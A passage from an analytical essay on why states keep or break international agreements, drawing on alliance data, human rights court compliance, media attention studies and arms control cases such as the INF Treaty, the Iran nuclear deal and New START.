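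The estimated rate at which states keep their alliance commitments in war fell again when Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, corrected the data and extended them to cover 1816 to 2003. They found that states kept only 50 percent of these commitments. The rate was 66 percent before 1945 and 22 percent from 1945 on.

The rate also varied with the type of promise. States kept 78 percent of promises to stay neutral and 74 percent of promises to join in an attack, but only 41 percent of promises to defend an ally and 37 percent of promises not to attack each other. The burden of keeping a promise does not explain this order well. Staying neutral is a light burden and defending an ally is a heavy one, so the gap between them fits the core-interest view, but joining an attack is a heavy burden too. States probably sign offensive alliances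 shortly before a war they already want to fight, which makes those promises easy to keep. A promise not to attack requires no soldiers or money, but states broke it most often, perhaps because they tend to make such promises to neighbours they distrust.

The low figure since 1945 seems a poor measure of what allies would do in a serious war. FFI, the Norwegian defence research institute, cites a study which found that the United States had kept none of its alliance commitments since the Second World War. Yet most American alliances have lasted throughout that period, which would be strange if the allies thought them worthless. Many of the wars in the count may have been small or distant ones in which an ally neither needed help nor asked for it.

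Alliance records are also subject to a selection effect, in the opposite direction from the one Downs and colleagues describe. Alliance promises enter these figures only when war breaks out. If an enemy believes that a country's allies will fight, it may decide not to attack, and the promise is never counted. Wars are therefore more likely to test promises that already looked weak. Selection makes compliance look better than it is for ordinary treaties and worse than it is for defence pacts. A comparison of trade or aviation agreements with alliances would show a large gap in favour of the minor agreements, and part of it would exist even if governments were equally faithful to both.

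Nieman and Gibler, writing for IGCC, a research institute of the University of California, conclude that whether allies keep their word depends on the strategic situation and their opportunities to back out, not on whether they are democracies. This is closer to the realist account than to most others. But they do not compare high and low stakes, because almost every promise in the alliance data is about war.

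### Parts of the same judgment

Human rights courts often give a government several orders in a single judgment. After police officers have killed a prisoner, for example, a court might tell the government to compensate the family, apologise, change the law and prosecute the officers. The country, court, date and facts are the same for each order, so differences in compliance must come from the orders themselves.

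In *Partial Compliance* (2010), Hawkins and Jacoby compared the European and Inter-American courts of human rights. They found that governments commonly carry out only some parts of a judgment, do something similar to what the court ordered, or comply very slowly. Orders to pay money are among those that governments obey most readily, while orders to investigate and punish the people responsible are among those they obey least readily.

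Orders to pay compensation and orders to prosecute differ mainly in how politically difficult they are at home. A finance ministry can pay compensation without asking anyone's permission. A prosecution needs cooperation from police, prosecutors and judges, and may set the government against its own army. Where the army has overthrown governments before, an order to prosecute could affect the government's hold on power, so the political difficulty of complying is hard to separate from the stakes. Comparing these orders is still fairer than comparing, say, a fishing treaty with a missile treaty. But governments join these courts voluntarily, and the orders also differ in how many officials must act and how easily outsiders can check compliance.

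Scoring a judgment as a whole would also be misleading. Suppose a government obeys three of four orders but ignores the order to prosecute. A researcher who requires full compliance records a failure, and one who accepts substantial compliance may record a success. Neither record would show that the government disobeyed only the order that mattered most to it.

### Treaty effects by field

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman and colleagues collected 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature of treaty design that seemed able to improve these weaker treaties.

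This is weak evidence that states keep agreements on minor matters, because it compares fields, and an issue's field is a poor guide to its stakes. Trade, finance and the environment all belong to low politics, yet environmental treaties did badly. The result fits the argument of Downs and colleagues better, since trade and finance are the fields in which other governments and investors can most easily punish a breach.

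Hoffman and colleagues also measured effects rather than compliance, and the two can differ greatly. States complied fully with the Kyoto Protocol, but the treaty did not cause most of that compliance. A human rights treaty might change the behaviour of several governments even if none of them complies fully. The comparison between fields is also rough, because researchers on trade can count the value of goods crossing a border every year, while researchers on torture depend on reports of something that governments hide. If a treaty on torture encourages victims to come forward, reports may rise even as torture falls.

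### Data that would answer the question

To test whether high stakes make states break agreements, researchers would need to score each obligation separately, because one treaty can contain both trivial and vital ones. The Soviet Union, for instance, broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's rule on radars while keeping to its basic bargain. The International Peace Institute's *Understanding Compliance With UN Security Council* (2013) is the guide to a useful model, a project that covers more than 1,500 separate demands the Security Council made in civil wars between 1989 and 2003. The Council also imposes these demands, so the parties to a civil war cannot choose only the ones they already intend to obey. However, the Council does choose what to demand, and its five permanent members can veto demands on themselves.

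Researchers would have to score the stakes of each obligation separately for each government, using evidence from before that government signed. They would also need to measure how deep the obligation is, how burdensome it is to carry out, how soon others would notice a breach, and whether a breach could win a lasting advantage. They would have to measure public attention separately. The data should include proposals governments rejected and treaties they left lawfully. Otherwise a government that refuses every demanding treaty will look more faithful than one that signs several and breaks one.

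Researchers would need only about 200 obligations in each group to tell a compliance rate of 90 percent from one of 80 percent with reasonable confidence. They would need more if many of the obligations belonged to the same few governments, since a government that breaks one promise may be more likely to break another.

Even good data of this kind would leave room for doubt, because governments write high-stakes agreements differently from minor ones. A better test would use obligations whose stakes changed after governments accepted them. For example, two states might settle a border decades before a company finds oil beside it. Neither government could have taken the oil into account when it signed, so researchers could compare how well the states respected the border before and after the discovery, and compare that border with similar ones where nobody found oil.

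The border between Venezuela and Guyana shows why a single case cannot establish whether higher stakes reduce compliance. An arbitration award settled the border in 1899, and Venezuela accepted it for about sixty years before declaring it void in 1962. After ExxonMobil announced a large discovery of oil off Guyana in 2015, Venezuela pressed its claim much harder, and in 2023 it held a referendum on annexing the disputed region. The oil probably raised the stakes of a quarrel that had other causes, and only a comparison across many borders could separate the effect of the stakes from those causes.

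## Does public attention help or hurt compliance?

Venezuela's referendum raised public attention as well as tension. A government that has just asked its voters to claim a province can't quietly accept a court ruling that gives the province to a neighbour, so this kind of attention makes an agreement harder to keep. Many scholars nevertheless expect attention to improve compliance, because voters who notice a breach can punish the government for it. Both arguments are about public attention, not the stakes for the government.

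### Why voters might punish a breach or a concession

Most treaties have no outside body to enforce them, and voters can partly make up for this. According to Morse and Pratt (2022) in *Strategies of Contestation*, someone must first reveal the breach, and citizens must then blame their own government, think worse of it and act on that opinion, for instance at an election. Press coverage spreads news of the breach and informs the people who gain from compliance, whom Dai sees as a treaty's main defenders at home.

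The opposite view starts from audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home when they abandon a public position. *Audience, agenda setting, and issue salience in international negotiations* argues that these costs rise with public attention, because the general public cares more about national honour than interest groups do and knows less about the issue, so it punishes retreat more heavily.

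Audience costs can encourage or discourage compliance, depending on what the leader has said. A president loses support for breaking a treaty after promising voters to respect it, but also for complying after vowing never to bow to foreigners. Weiss and Wallace expect the second kind of backlash if Beijing gives way on Taiwan.

Secrecy can help a government keep its word. When the United States agreed in 1962 to take its missiles out of Turkey, Robert Kennedy warned the Soviet ambassador that the deal was off if Moscow published it. The administration did not want its allies or American voters to see it trading away NATO's weapons under pressure, and it probably found the promise easier to keep because few people knew about it.

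### Newspaper coverage of human rights rulings

The most direct evidence that attention helps comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 members of the Council of Europe. The court cannot force a government to obey its rulings.

Simply comparing famous rulings with obscure ones would be misleading, because reporters like dramatic cases, such as those about terrorism suspects, and governments may find these rulings especially hard to carry out. States could then comply less with widely covered rulings even if the coverage itself helped. Reis (2024), in *From Transparency to Information*, found that some human rights seem to draw more coverage than others.

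Reis and Garz (2025), in *Media Attention and Compliance With the European Court of Human Rights*, get around this problem by looking at what else was in the news. Newspapers have limited space, so a ruling gets less coverage if it comes out in the same week as a major earthquake. The earthquake is unrelated to the ruling's importance or how hard it will be to carry out, so it reduces coverage more or less at random.

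This example uses invented figures to show how the calculation works. Suppose 100 rulings come out in ordinary weeks and get ten newspaper articles each, and governments carry out 60 of them. Another 100 come out during disasters and get six articles each, and governments carry out 54. If the two groups are otherwise alike, having four fewer articles per ruling lowered compliance by six percentage points, or 1.5 points per article.

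Reis and Garz conclude that the more coverage a ruling receives, the more likely governments are to comply. They collected data in 46 countries, according to the podcast interview *How can we research the impact of European human rights rulings?* Reis (2024) also used natural disasters in *Does Salience Matter?* and linked public attention to faster compliance.

The method works only if disasters affect compliance solely through news coverage. A flood in the country that has to carry out the ruling might also take up its ministers' time, which would make coverage seem to help compliance more than it does, so a disaster on another continent is a better test.

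The method also measures the effect of coverage only on rulings that newspapers would report in a quiet week and drop in a busy one. Compliance can be much worse for rulings that make the front page whatever else is happening. In 2005 the court ruled against Britain's blanket ban on prisoner voting. The ruling became notorious, and in 2011 members of parliament voted 234 to 22 to keep the ban. The Council of Europe accepted Britain's response only in 2017, after the government offered small changes that affected few prisoners. The stakes for the British government were low throughout, but the attention came largely from people who wanted it to refuse to comply.

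In *Delayed but not Derailed*, Stiansen found that governments take longer to comply with rulings that require a new law, but do not defy them more often in the long run. These rulings give opponents a debate and a vote, so we would expect more defiance if open controversy usually led to it. The British case may therefore be unusual. However, needing a new law is only a rough sign of public attention, since parliaments pass many laws that hardly anyone notices.

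Compliance is also hard to define here. A committee of the Council of Europe (2025) warned that the number of a state's unresolved cases is not very informative, because a state can often reduce it just by paying compensation. Coverage that only makes governments pay faster would matter much less than coverage that makes them reform their police.

### Attention and European environmental law

European Union members must write EU directives into national law by a deadline, a step called transposition. *Issue salience in the European Policy Process* (Spendzharova and Versluis, 2013) examines how late ten countries were in transposing 143 environmental directives adopted between 1996 and 2008. Denmark was 182 days late on average and Italy 592.

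They measured salience with surveys that asked whether protecting the environment should be a priority for the Union, which is closer to public attention. They also used the space that ruling parties gave the environment in their manifestos and whether a Green party was in office, which are closer to the issue's importance for the government.

Spendzharova and Versluis estimate the chance that a country that has not finished transposing a directive will do so at a given moment. A Green party in government raised this chance by 54 percent. Each extra percentage point of the public that called the environment a priority raised it by about 2 percent, which they describe as a very small effect. But public opinion can differ by much more than one point. If the effect compounds, a ten-point difference would make a country about 22 percent more likely to finish at any given moment. The larger problem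 is that the estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds.

Spendzharova and Versluis also report that a government's own interest in the environment speeds up transposition at first and slows it down from 191 days after the deadline. They had expected some delay, because a government that cares about a subject may examine the new law more closely. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because the estimated effect was too small to distinguish from zero at each delay they examined, from 62 to 837 days.

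Other factors mattered more than public attention. Countries were clearly faster if they had less corruption, which Spendzharova and Versluis use as a sign of capable administration, or if they only had to amend an existing law. The managerial school would expect both results.

The surveys also measure concern about the environment in general, and few voters will have heard of any particular directive. Governments may have moved faster because they shared their voters' concern, even if no voters were watching. Passing a law is also only the first step in compliance. Spendzharova and Versluis cite earlier research that found a directive on chemical safety sheets had little practical effect because hardly anyone paid attention to it. Another study they cite found that salience combined with domestic opposition leads to inadequate compliance, which may explain why attention helps in some cases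 and hurts in others.

### Voters who excuse a breach

Leaders don't wait in silence for voters to judge them. Morse and Pratt asked 2,529 Americans in May 2020 to imagine that a future American government had broken a treaty on torture, trade or chemical weapons. Some respondents read only about the breach. Others also read one of three kinds of response, in which the government:

- apologised or promised to follow the rules more closely;
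- blamed a junior official and fired them;
- attacked the treaty, either by putting American interests first or by denying that the international body had any authority.

Every kind of response won the government more support than silence did. When it apologised or recommitted itself, the share of respondents who expected it to break the rules again fell from over 60 percent to 45 percent. When it attacked the treaty, respondents thought it less law-abiding but more loyal to its own citizens. But respondents thought best of the government when a later review found that it had complied after all.

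The experiment leaves out opposition parties and campaigners, who would normally dispute the government's story, so excuses probably work less well in real politics. But the cleared government may have gained some sympathy for being falsely accused, which would exaggerate the reward for compliance.

Results were much the same for all three treaties, although chemical weapons bear more on national security than tariffs do. Respondents' foreign policy views made more difference, with hawks giving a government less credit for being honest and law-abiding. A leader who depends on hawkish voters may therefore gain from publicising a breach. When the International Criminal Court considered investigating American conduct in Afghanistan, the Trump administration could have played the matter down, but it denounced the court, imposed sanctions on its officials and presented itself as the protector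 of American citizens.

People with strong opinions on a policy can also care less about whether it breaks an agreement. In a 2014 survey experiment on trade, the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin found that breaking an agreement mainly bothered people who had no firm views on trade. Those who felt strongly for or against protection cared much less. Because high attention often goes with firm views, voters may care least about the promise itself in the disputes they follow most closely.

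However, a promise can change the views of a large share of the public. In *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2019) asked Americans about cutting carbon emissions by 25 percent, at $32 a month for a typical household. Support was 64 percent if the United States had stayed out of the Paris climate agreement and 78 percent if it had joined and pledged the cut, even though the agreement has no penalties. In further experiments, most people supported cheap policies with or without a pledge and rejected very expensive ones even when their government had promised them. A pledge changed the majority's view mainly at prices in between. Public support is therefore likely to fail when an agreement becomes most burdensome.

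Hungary's government under Viktor Orbán gained votes by defying a court. According to a report published by G4Media (2025), it treated its restrictions on minority rights as non-negotiable because they were central to its electoral appeal. Voters were watching and approved, and the government openly refused to comply. On judicial independence, a technical subject that affected its hold on power more directly, it tended to pretend to comply by making superficial changes.

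### Judges who avoid sensitive rulings

Political pressure can also change what a court demands. Yildiz and Yüksel (2025), in *International Courts and Selective Restraint in Times of Backlash*, studied 6,430 claims before the European Court of Human Rights under the ban on torture and inhuman treatment. They define "salience" as the importance governments attach to an issue, which is closer to stakes than to public attention. But they count public opinion and domestic opposition among the reasons an issue becomes important to a government.

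At a conference in Izmir in April 2011, Sweden, Slovakia, Turkey and Russia complained about the role of the European Court of Human Rights in asylum and migration cases. Yildiz and Yüksel compared claims about sending people back to places where they risked torture with all other claims under the ban on torture, before and after the conference. The share of rulings against governments fell for the deportation claims and rose for the others, widening the gap between them by about 27 percentage points. The court had therefore not softened its view of the ban in general.

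Governments might have earned better rulings by treating asylum seekers better, but Yildiz and Yüksel point out that many European countries were tightening their policies. The court was also becoming more lenient towards established democracies, which are often the defendants in deportation cases, but that can't be the whole explanation because the drop also appeared among less secure democracies. Yildiz and Yüksel admit that they have no direct evidence of the judges' motives, and deportation claims are only about 5 percent of the total.

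If judges do hold back, compliance will look better than it is. A government that deports someone to face torture counts as compliant if the court finds no violation, and governments will have fewer unpopular rulings to ignore. This is a selection effect like the one Downs and colleagues describe, except that judges make the rules less demanding after states have signed.

### Evidence from outside the democracies

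Most of this evidence comes from democracies. Morse and Pratt surveyed only Americans, as did Tingley and Tomz, and all ten countries in the environmental study held competitive elections. The newspaper study covers the Council of Europe, which includes countries such as Turkey and Azerbaijan, where the press is much less free and voters can't easily remove the government. But the average effect across all members could be positive even if coverage made no difference in those countries.

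Public attention may affect compliance less in authoritarian states. Stiansen (2019, *Directing Compliance?*) argues that defying the European Court of Human Rights does a government more political damage where the media are critical, civil society is active, courts are independent and elections are free. An authoritarian government can also decide which issues the public hears about, as China did when it kept its border deaths out of the news.

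Such control is incomplete. Iran shot down a passenger plane in January 2020 and denied it, but as evidence came out it admitted responsibility, apologised and blamed human error. China began publishing hourly air quality figures after people in Beijing learned how bad the smog was. Public attention can evidently put pressure on authoritarian governments, but these cases involved an admission and a change in domestic policy. Neither shows that attention would make such a government keep an international agreement it wanted to break.

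### When attention and stakes push in opposite directions

The repeated game from the discussion of enforcement shows how the two forces interact. Let v be the domestic support that a government loses by breaking an agreement, in the same units as the other payoffs. It is positive if voters want the agreement kept and negative if they would applaud a breach. The government complies if

k(T − R) ≤ kδ(R − P)/(1 − δ) + c + v.

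As before, k is the stakes, δ is how much the government values the future, and c is the damage to its reputation abroad. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and c = 2, the government keeps the following agreements:

| Effect of a breach on support at home | Impatient government (δ = 0.4) | Patient government (δ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 2 (v = 2) | Stakes up to 6 | All |
| None (v = 0) | Stakes up to 3 | All |
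| Gains 2 (v = −2) | None | All |
| Gains 5 (v = −5) | None | Stakes of 3 or more |

In the top row, public attention encourages compliance, while higher stakes discourage it. When voters want the treaty kept, an impatient government will comply at stakes up to twice as high as it would otherwise. Above that level, the temptation to cheat outweighs the pressure from voters.

In the bottom right cell, contrary to the usual claim, a patient government whose voters would enjoy a breach breaks its minor agreements and keeps its major ones, because losing a major agreement would hurt it more than the voters' approval would help. Britain's long refusal to let prisoners vote fits this pattern, and the American attack on the International Criminal Court may fit it too.

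The table assumes that voters react equally strongly whatever the stakes. They would probably react far more strongly to an issue like Taiwan than to a minor one, so hostile attention could defeat a major agreement as well. High stakes and hostile attention would then both make compliance less likely.

Even when the public favors compliance, its attention helps only if voters learn of a breach in time. If a state hides a weapon, voters depend on inspectors or intelligence agencies to find it and then on a government willing to publish the discovery. By then, the cheating state may already have its advantage.

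## Have states kept treaties on security and territory?

Scholars have long thought that security agreements are more fragile than trade agreements. The strong version of the claim, that agreements never bind a state on its core interests, should therefore hold best for weapons and borders. One clear counterexample would disprove it. The claim is about stakes, but public attention also affected a few of the cases.

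### Why security agreements are harder to make

Jervis (1982), in *Security regimes*, argued that governments find it harder to build lasting rules for security than for the economy. Security is more competitive, mistakes are harder to undo, and no government can be sure how much security it has or needs. He found one success, the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers restrained themselves after Napoleon's defeat because each expected the others to do the same. He did not think American-Soviet relations counted as another, since the rules between them mostly reflected the two governments' power and interests.

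Two years later, Lipson made a similar comparison in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, using the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma. Economic and security relations can have the same basic structure, but a cooperating state loses much more, and faster, if its partner betrays it on security. Mearsheimer also stressed this danger.

Neither argument implies that governments will break the security agreements they sign. The main effect may be the one Fearon described, that governments never sign if they fear the other side will cheat.

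### Inspectors who see too much

Rivals would both save money if they agreed to arm less, and armies took about 2.2 percent of the world's output in 2016. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think governments refuse the inspections such agreements need because inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn other things, including how best to attack the places they visit. The usual explanation for the lack of agreements is that each rival fears the other will cheat in secret, but a government that wanted to prove its honesty could let foreign inspectors look wherever they liked.

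In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. With simplified notation, the first state resists the temptation to cheat secretly if

δ[p + d(1 − p)]S ≥ δpG − q.

Here δ measures how much the state values the future, as before, and the other letters mean the following:

- p is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period.
- d is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded.
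- S is the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance.
- G is what the state would gain from a successful programme.
- q is the cost of trying.

The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, either because the weapon becomes known or because someone detects the programme first. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost.

Suppose that δ = 0.9, S = 3, G = 6 and q = 0.1. If the programme has a 20 percent chance of succeeding in each period, the other side needs only about a 20 percent chance of detecting it. If the programme has a 40 percent chance, the other side needs about a 60 percent chance. Multiplying S, G and q by the stakes would change neither result, as in the simpler repeated game. Whether the deal holds depends on how quickly a cheater could arm, how much it would gain from the weapons and how well others can detect the programme.

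Too much inspection can also undermine a deal. The more the inspectors learn, the better their own side would do in a war, and at some point that side would rather fight than keep the deal. The two sides can't make a deal if deterring cheating takes more inspection than the inspected state can safely allow. If inspections revealed only cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon.

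Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War fits this account well. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. It had good reason to fear them, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

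Iraq had largely met the demand to disarm, which seems the harder one, but defied the demand to let others check. The case is weaker evidence about agreements that states enter freely, because the United Nations imposed these terms on a defeated country, and Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended.

Governments need no inspectors when they can count a rival's weapons from outside. The naval treaties signed in Washington and London between the world wars limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could watch. Talks on armies and aircraft failed because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes, and Britain would not accept inspections, which the head of its navy feared would expose the "bareness of the cupboard". Satellites later made it possible to count nuclear missiles in silos from outside. Coe and Vaynman think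 this is why American-Soviet talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964 but similar talks led to the 1972 agreements.

The trade-off better explains which treaties governments sign than which ones they keep. Battleships were just as easy to count in the mid-1930s as in 1922, but Japan and Germany abandoned the naval limits once their aims changed. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they examined account for about 40 percent of all military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, and other causes may have contributed to each failure to stop them. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to sign.

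### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that looked after the treaty, broke it almost from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, which grew into part of a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people.

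The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. A senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet weapons programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed. Since 2021 the US State Department has said that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

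The Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is the best evidence for the strong version of the claim, because a great power cheated on a security treaty for as long as it could hide it. But the United States had the same obligations and a similar security interest, and as far as anyone knows it complied. It had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they added little to its nuclear arsenal. The treaty therefore did little to cause American compliance, which is an example of the selection effect. The two governments valued the weapons differently, and the treaty apparently changed neither government's view.

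### Russia and intermediate-range missiles

Mobile missiles were harder to watch than missiles in silos, so the United States and the Soviet Union needed inspections to ban them. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections at home, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and manufacturing methods. In the second round, they proposed intrusive inspections at a single factory. They also designed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide incompetence than to protect real secrets.

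The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and inspections continued until 2001. The United States later concluded that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile by about 2008. It made the accusation public in 2014 and reported in 2017 that Russia had deployed the missile. Russia said that the missile's range was under 500 kilometres, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania. NATO governments endorsed the American finding in December 2018, but much of the evidence is still secret. The United States gave six months' notice and left in August 2019.

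Russia had complained for years that the treaty bound it but not neighbours such as China, and it could have withdrawn with the same six months' notice. If it broke the treaty instead, as the evidence suggests, it gained the missiles while the United States stayed bound, and it avoided blame for ending the agreement. The slow American response helped Russia. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually slow to act on breaches because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

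That criticism partly applies here, since five years passed between the public accusation and the withdrawal. But the missile did not suddenly shift the military balance in Russia's favor. The United States could still threaten the same targets with missiles from ships, submarines and aircraft, so it could wait and complain at little risk. The INF Treaty is therefore a mixed case. Both sides gave up a whole class of weapons, but the known breach began several years after the inspectors had left.

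### Iran's nuclear deal

Iran agreed in July 2015 to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The deal capped its enriched uranium at 300 kilograms and the enrichment level at 3.67 percent, and let it use about 5,000 of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90 percent. The limits were meant to increase the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from a few months to about a year, so that other governments would have time to respond. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the deal lowered the chance that cheating would succeed quickly.

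The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to these limits. In 2016 Iran twice exceeded the 130-tonne limit on heavy water, a liquid used in some reactors. Each time it was over by less than a tonne and then shipped the excess abroad.

The inspectors had continuous access to enrichment plants but no easy access to military bases, where Iran had reportedly tested the explosives that a bomb needs. Coe and Vaynman argue that an agreement was probably impossible without this gap. Inspections of the bases could have given the United States a list of targets. Enrichment plants contain few other secrets, and without enriched uranium the explosives are of little use.

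The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied. Iran stayed within the deal's uranium limits until July 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, the IAEA estimated that it had about 440 kilograms at that level, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The United Nations restored its sanctions that September. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, American negotiators took part in further nuclear talks with Iran before the United States and Israel began coordinated action against it in early 2026.

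Iran's conduct is probably the best evidence against the strong version. Its leaders treated enrichment as a national right and endured years of sanctions to keep it. Iran rapidly expanded enrichment after the deal collapsed, which suggests it would have done the same without a deal. The agreement didn't require Iran to give up enrichment altogether, and Iran complied because it expected sanctions relief. But under the strong version, no agreement on such an issue can hold a government back, and this one did for more than three years. The United States, which had less at stake, abandoned the deal first.

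### New START

The New START treaty, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Both met the limit by the deadline in February 2018, and each could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2022, during its war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. In the last full exchange of data, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads and the United States 1,420. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

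Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits after the suspension. However, a State Department report described in Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* found that Russia had refused inspections and failed to supply regular data, which made it harder for the United States to verify the warhead limit. American officials also said that Russia might have gone slightly over the limit at times in 2024, though they ruled out any large-scale excess. Like Iraq, Russia was more willing to accept a limit on weapons than to keep proving that it complied.

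Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, calls the treaty a "hollow shell" from 2023 until it expired on 5 February 2026. He thinks a successor should focus on inspections and information exchange instead of numerical limits. This would centre the treaty on the obligations Russia found easiest to abandon, but it would also restore what the United States has missed most.

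New START's expiry was not a breach, and neither side has clearly started to build beyond the old limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The American government never formally replied, according to the Russian state-media report *US Sees Opportunity for Improved Treaty in New START Expiration* (Sputnik, 2026). The report quotes Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, telling senators in March that the treaty "no longer serves the national interest". Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, said he knew of no informal agreement to keep the limits, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia to Continue Compliance* (2026).

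Six months after the treaty expired, Russia and the United States were not negotiating a replacement, according to the Russian business newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Russia said it would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. The American campaigner Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, told the newspaper that he saw no sign that the United States had exceeded them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in findings summarised by Mail.ru's *SIPRI* (2026), judged that the number of Russian warheads was fairly stable but warned that the end of the treaty had made both arsenals harder to see.

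The United States wants any new agreement to include China, which has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) records that an American official proposed talks among several nuclear powers in February 2026. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), another Russian state-media report, but such a statement does not limit any weapons.

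Events since February suggest that New START was shallower than the Iran deal. Iran multiplied its stock of uranium after its deal collapsed, but the US and Russian arsenals apparently stayed much the same after New START expired. Neither government seems to have wanted many more warheads in the short term, perhaps because a few hundred extra would not protect it from retaliation. This comparison is provisional, because loading more warheads onto missiles takes time and outsiders can no longer count the warheads.

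### Who decides that a treaty has been broken?

Much of the public record of these breaches comes from the American government. The latest edition of its annual review seems to be the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, published in April 2025. In it, the United States assesses its own conduct first, then that of other states, including its rivals, under New START, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and other agreements. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized the 2020 edition for accusing other countries while offering little evidence.

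Some of the accusations are well founded. Russia openly refused inspections, so that breach is clear without American intelligence. Accusations about secret laboratories or very small nuclear tests are much harder for outsiders to judge. Counting breaches from these reports would probably overstate cheating by American rivals and understate cheating by the United States.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

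The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the largest test of whether agreements can restrain states on matters of security. It bars members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, and almost every country belongs. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today.

Countries that never wanted nuclear weapons had no reason not to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty may not be why they complied. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each state's general attitude towards such commitments from the other treaties it had joined, then compared members with non-members that had similar attitudes. Even after this adjustment, states that had ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear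 weapons.

Their method is better than a simple comparison, but a country's record on other treaties is an imperfect guide to how much it wants a bomb. Only a couple of dozen countries have ever seriously pursued or explored nuclear weapons, so a few cases can affect the estimate. Some countries also had reasons for restraint other than the treaty. South Korea ratified it in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to give up a secret weapons programme, and American troops were stationed there to protect it.

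North Korea is the clearest failure of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985, hid part of its plutonium production, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Once it had a weapon, no one could safely force it to give the weapon up. This was close to a true breakout under a treaty that has inspections and lets members leave on three months' notice. Iraq and Libya also ran secret nuclear weapons programmes while they were members, but neither obtained a bomb.

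*NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) reports that the treaty's members could not agree on a final document at their review conference in spring 2026. The two previous conferences also failed to produce one. These failures are a sign of disagreement, especially about disarmament by the nuclear powers, but they don't mean that members are breaking the ban on acquiring weapons.

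### Leaving the landmine ban

The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 banned anti-personnel landmines after a campaign that drew wide public attention, with help from Diana, Princess of Wales. More than 160 countries joined. As the danger from Russia grew after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some of these countries decided they needed the mines again.

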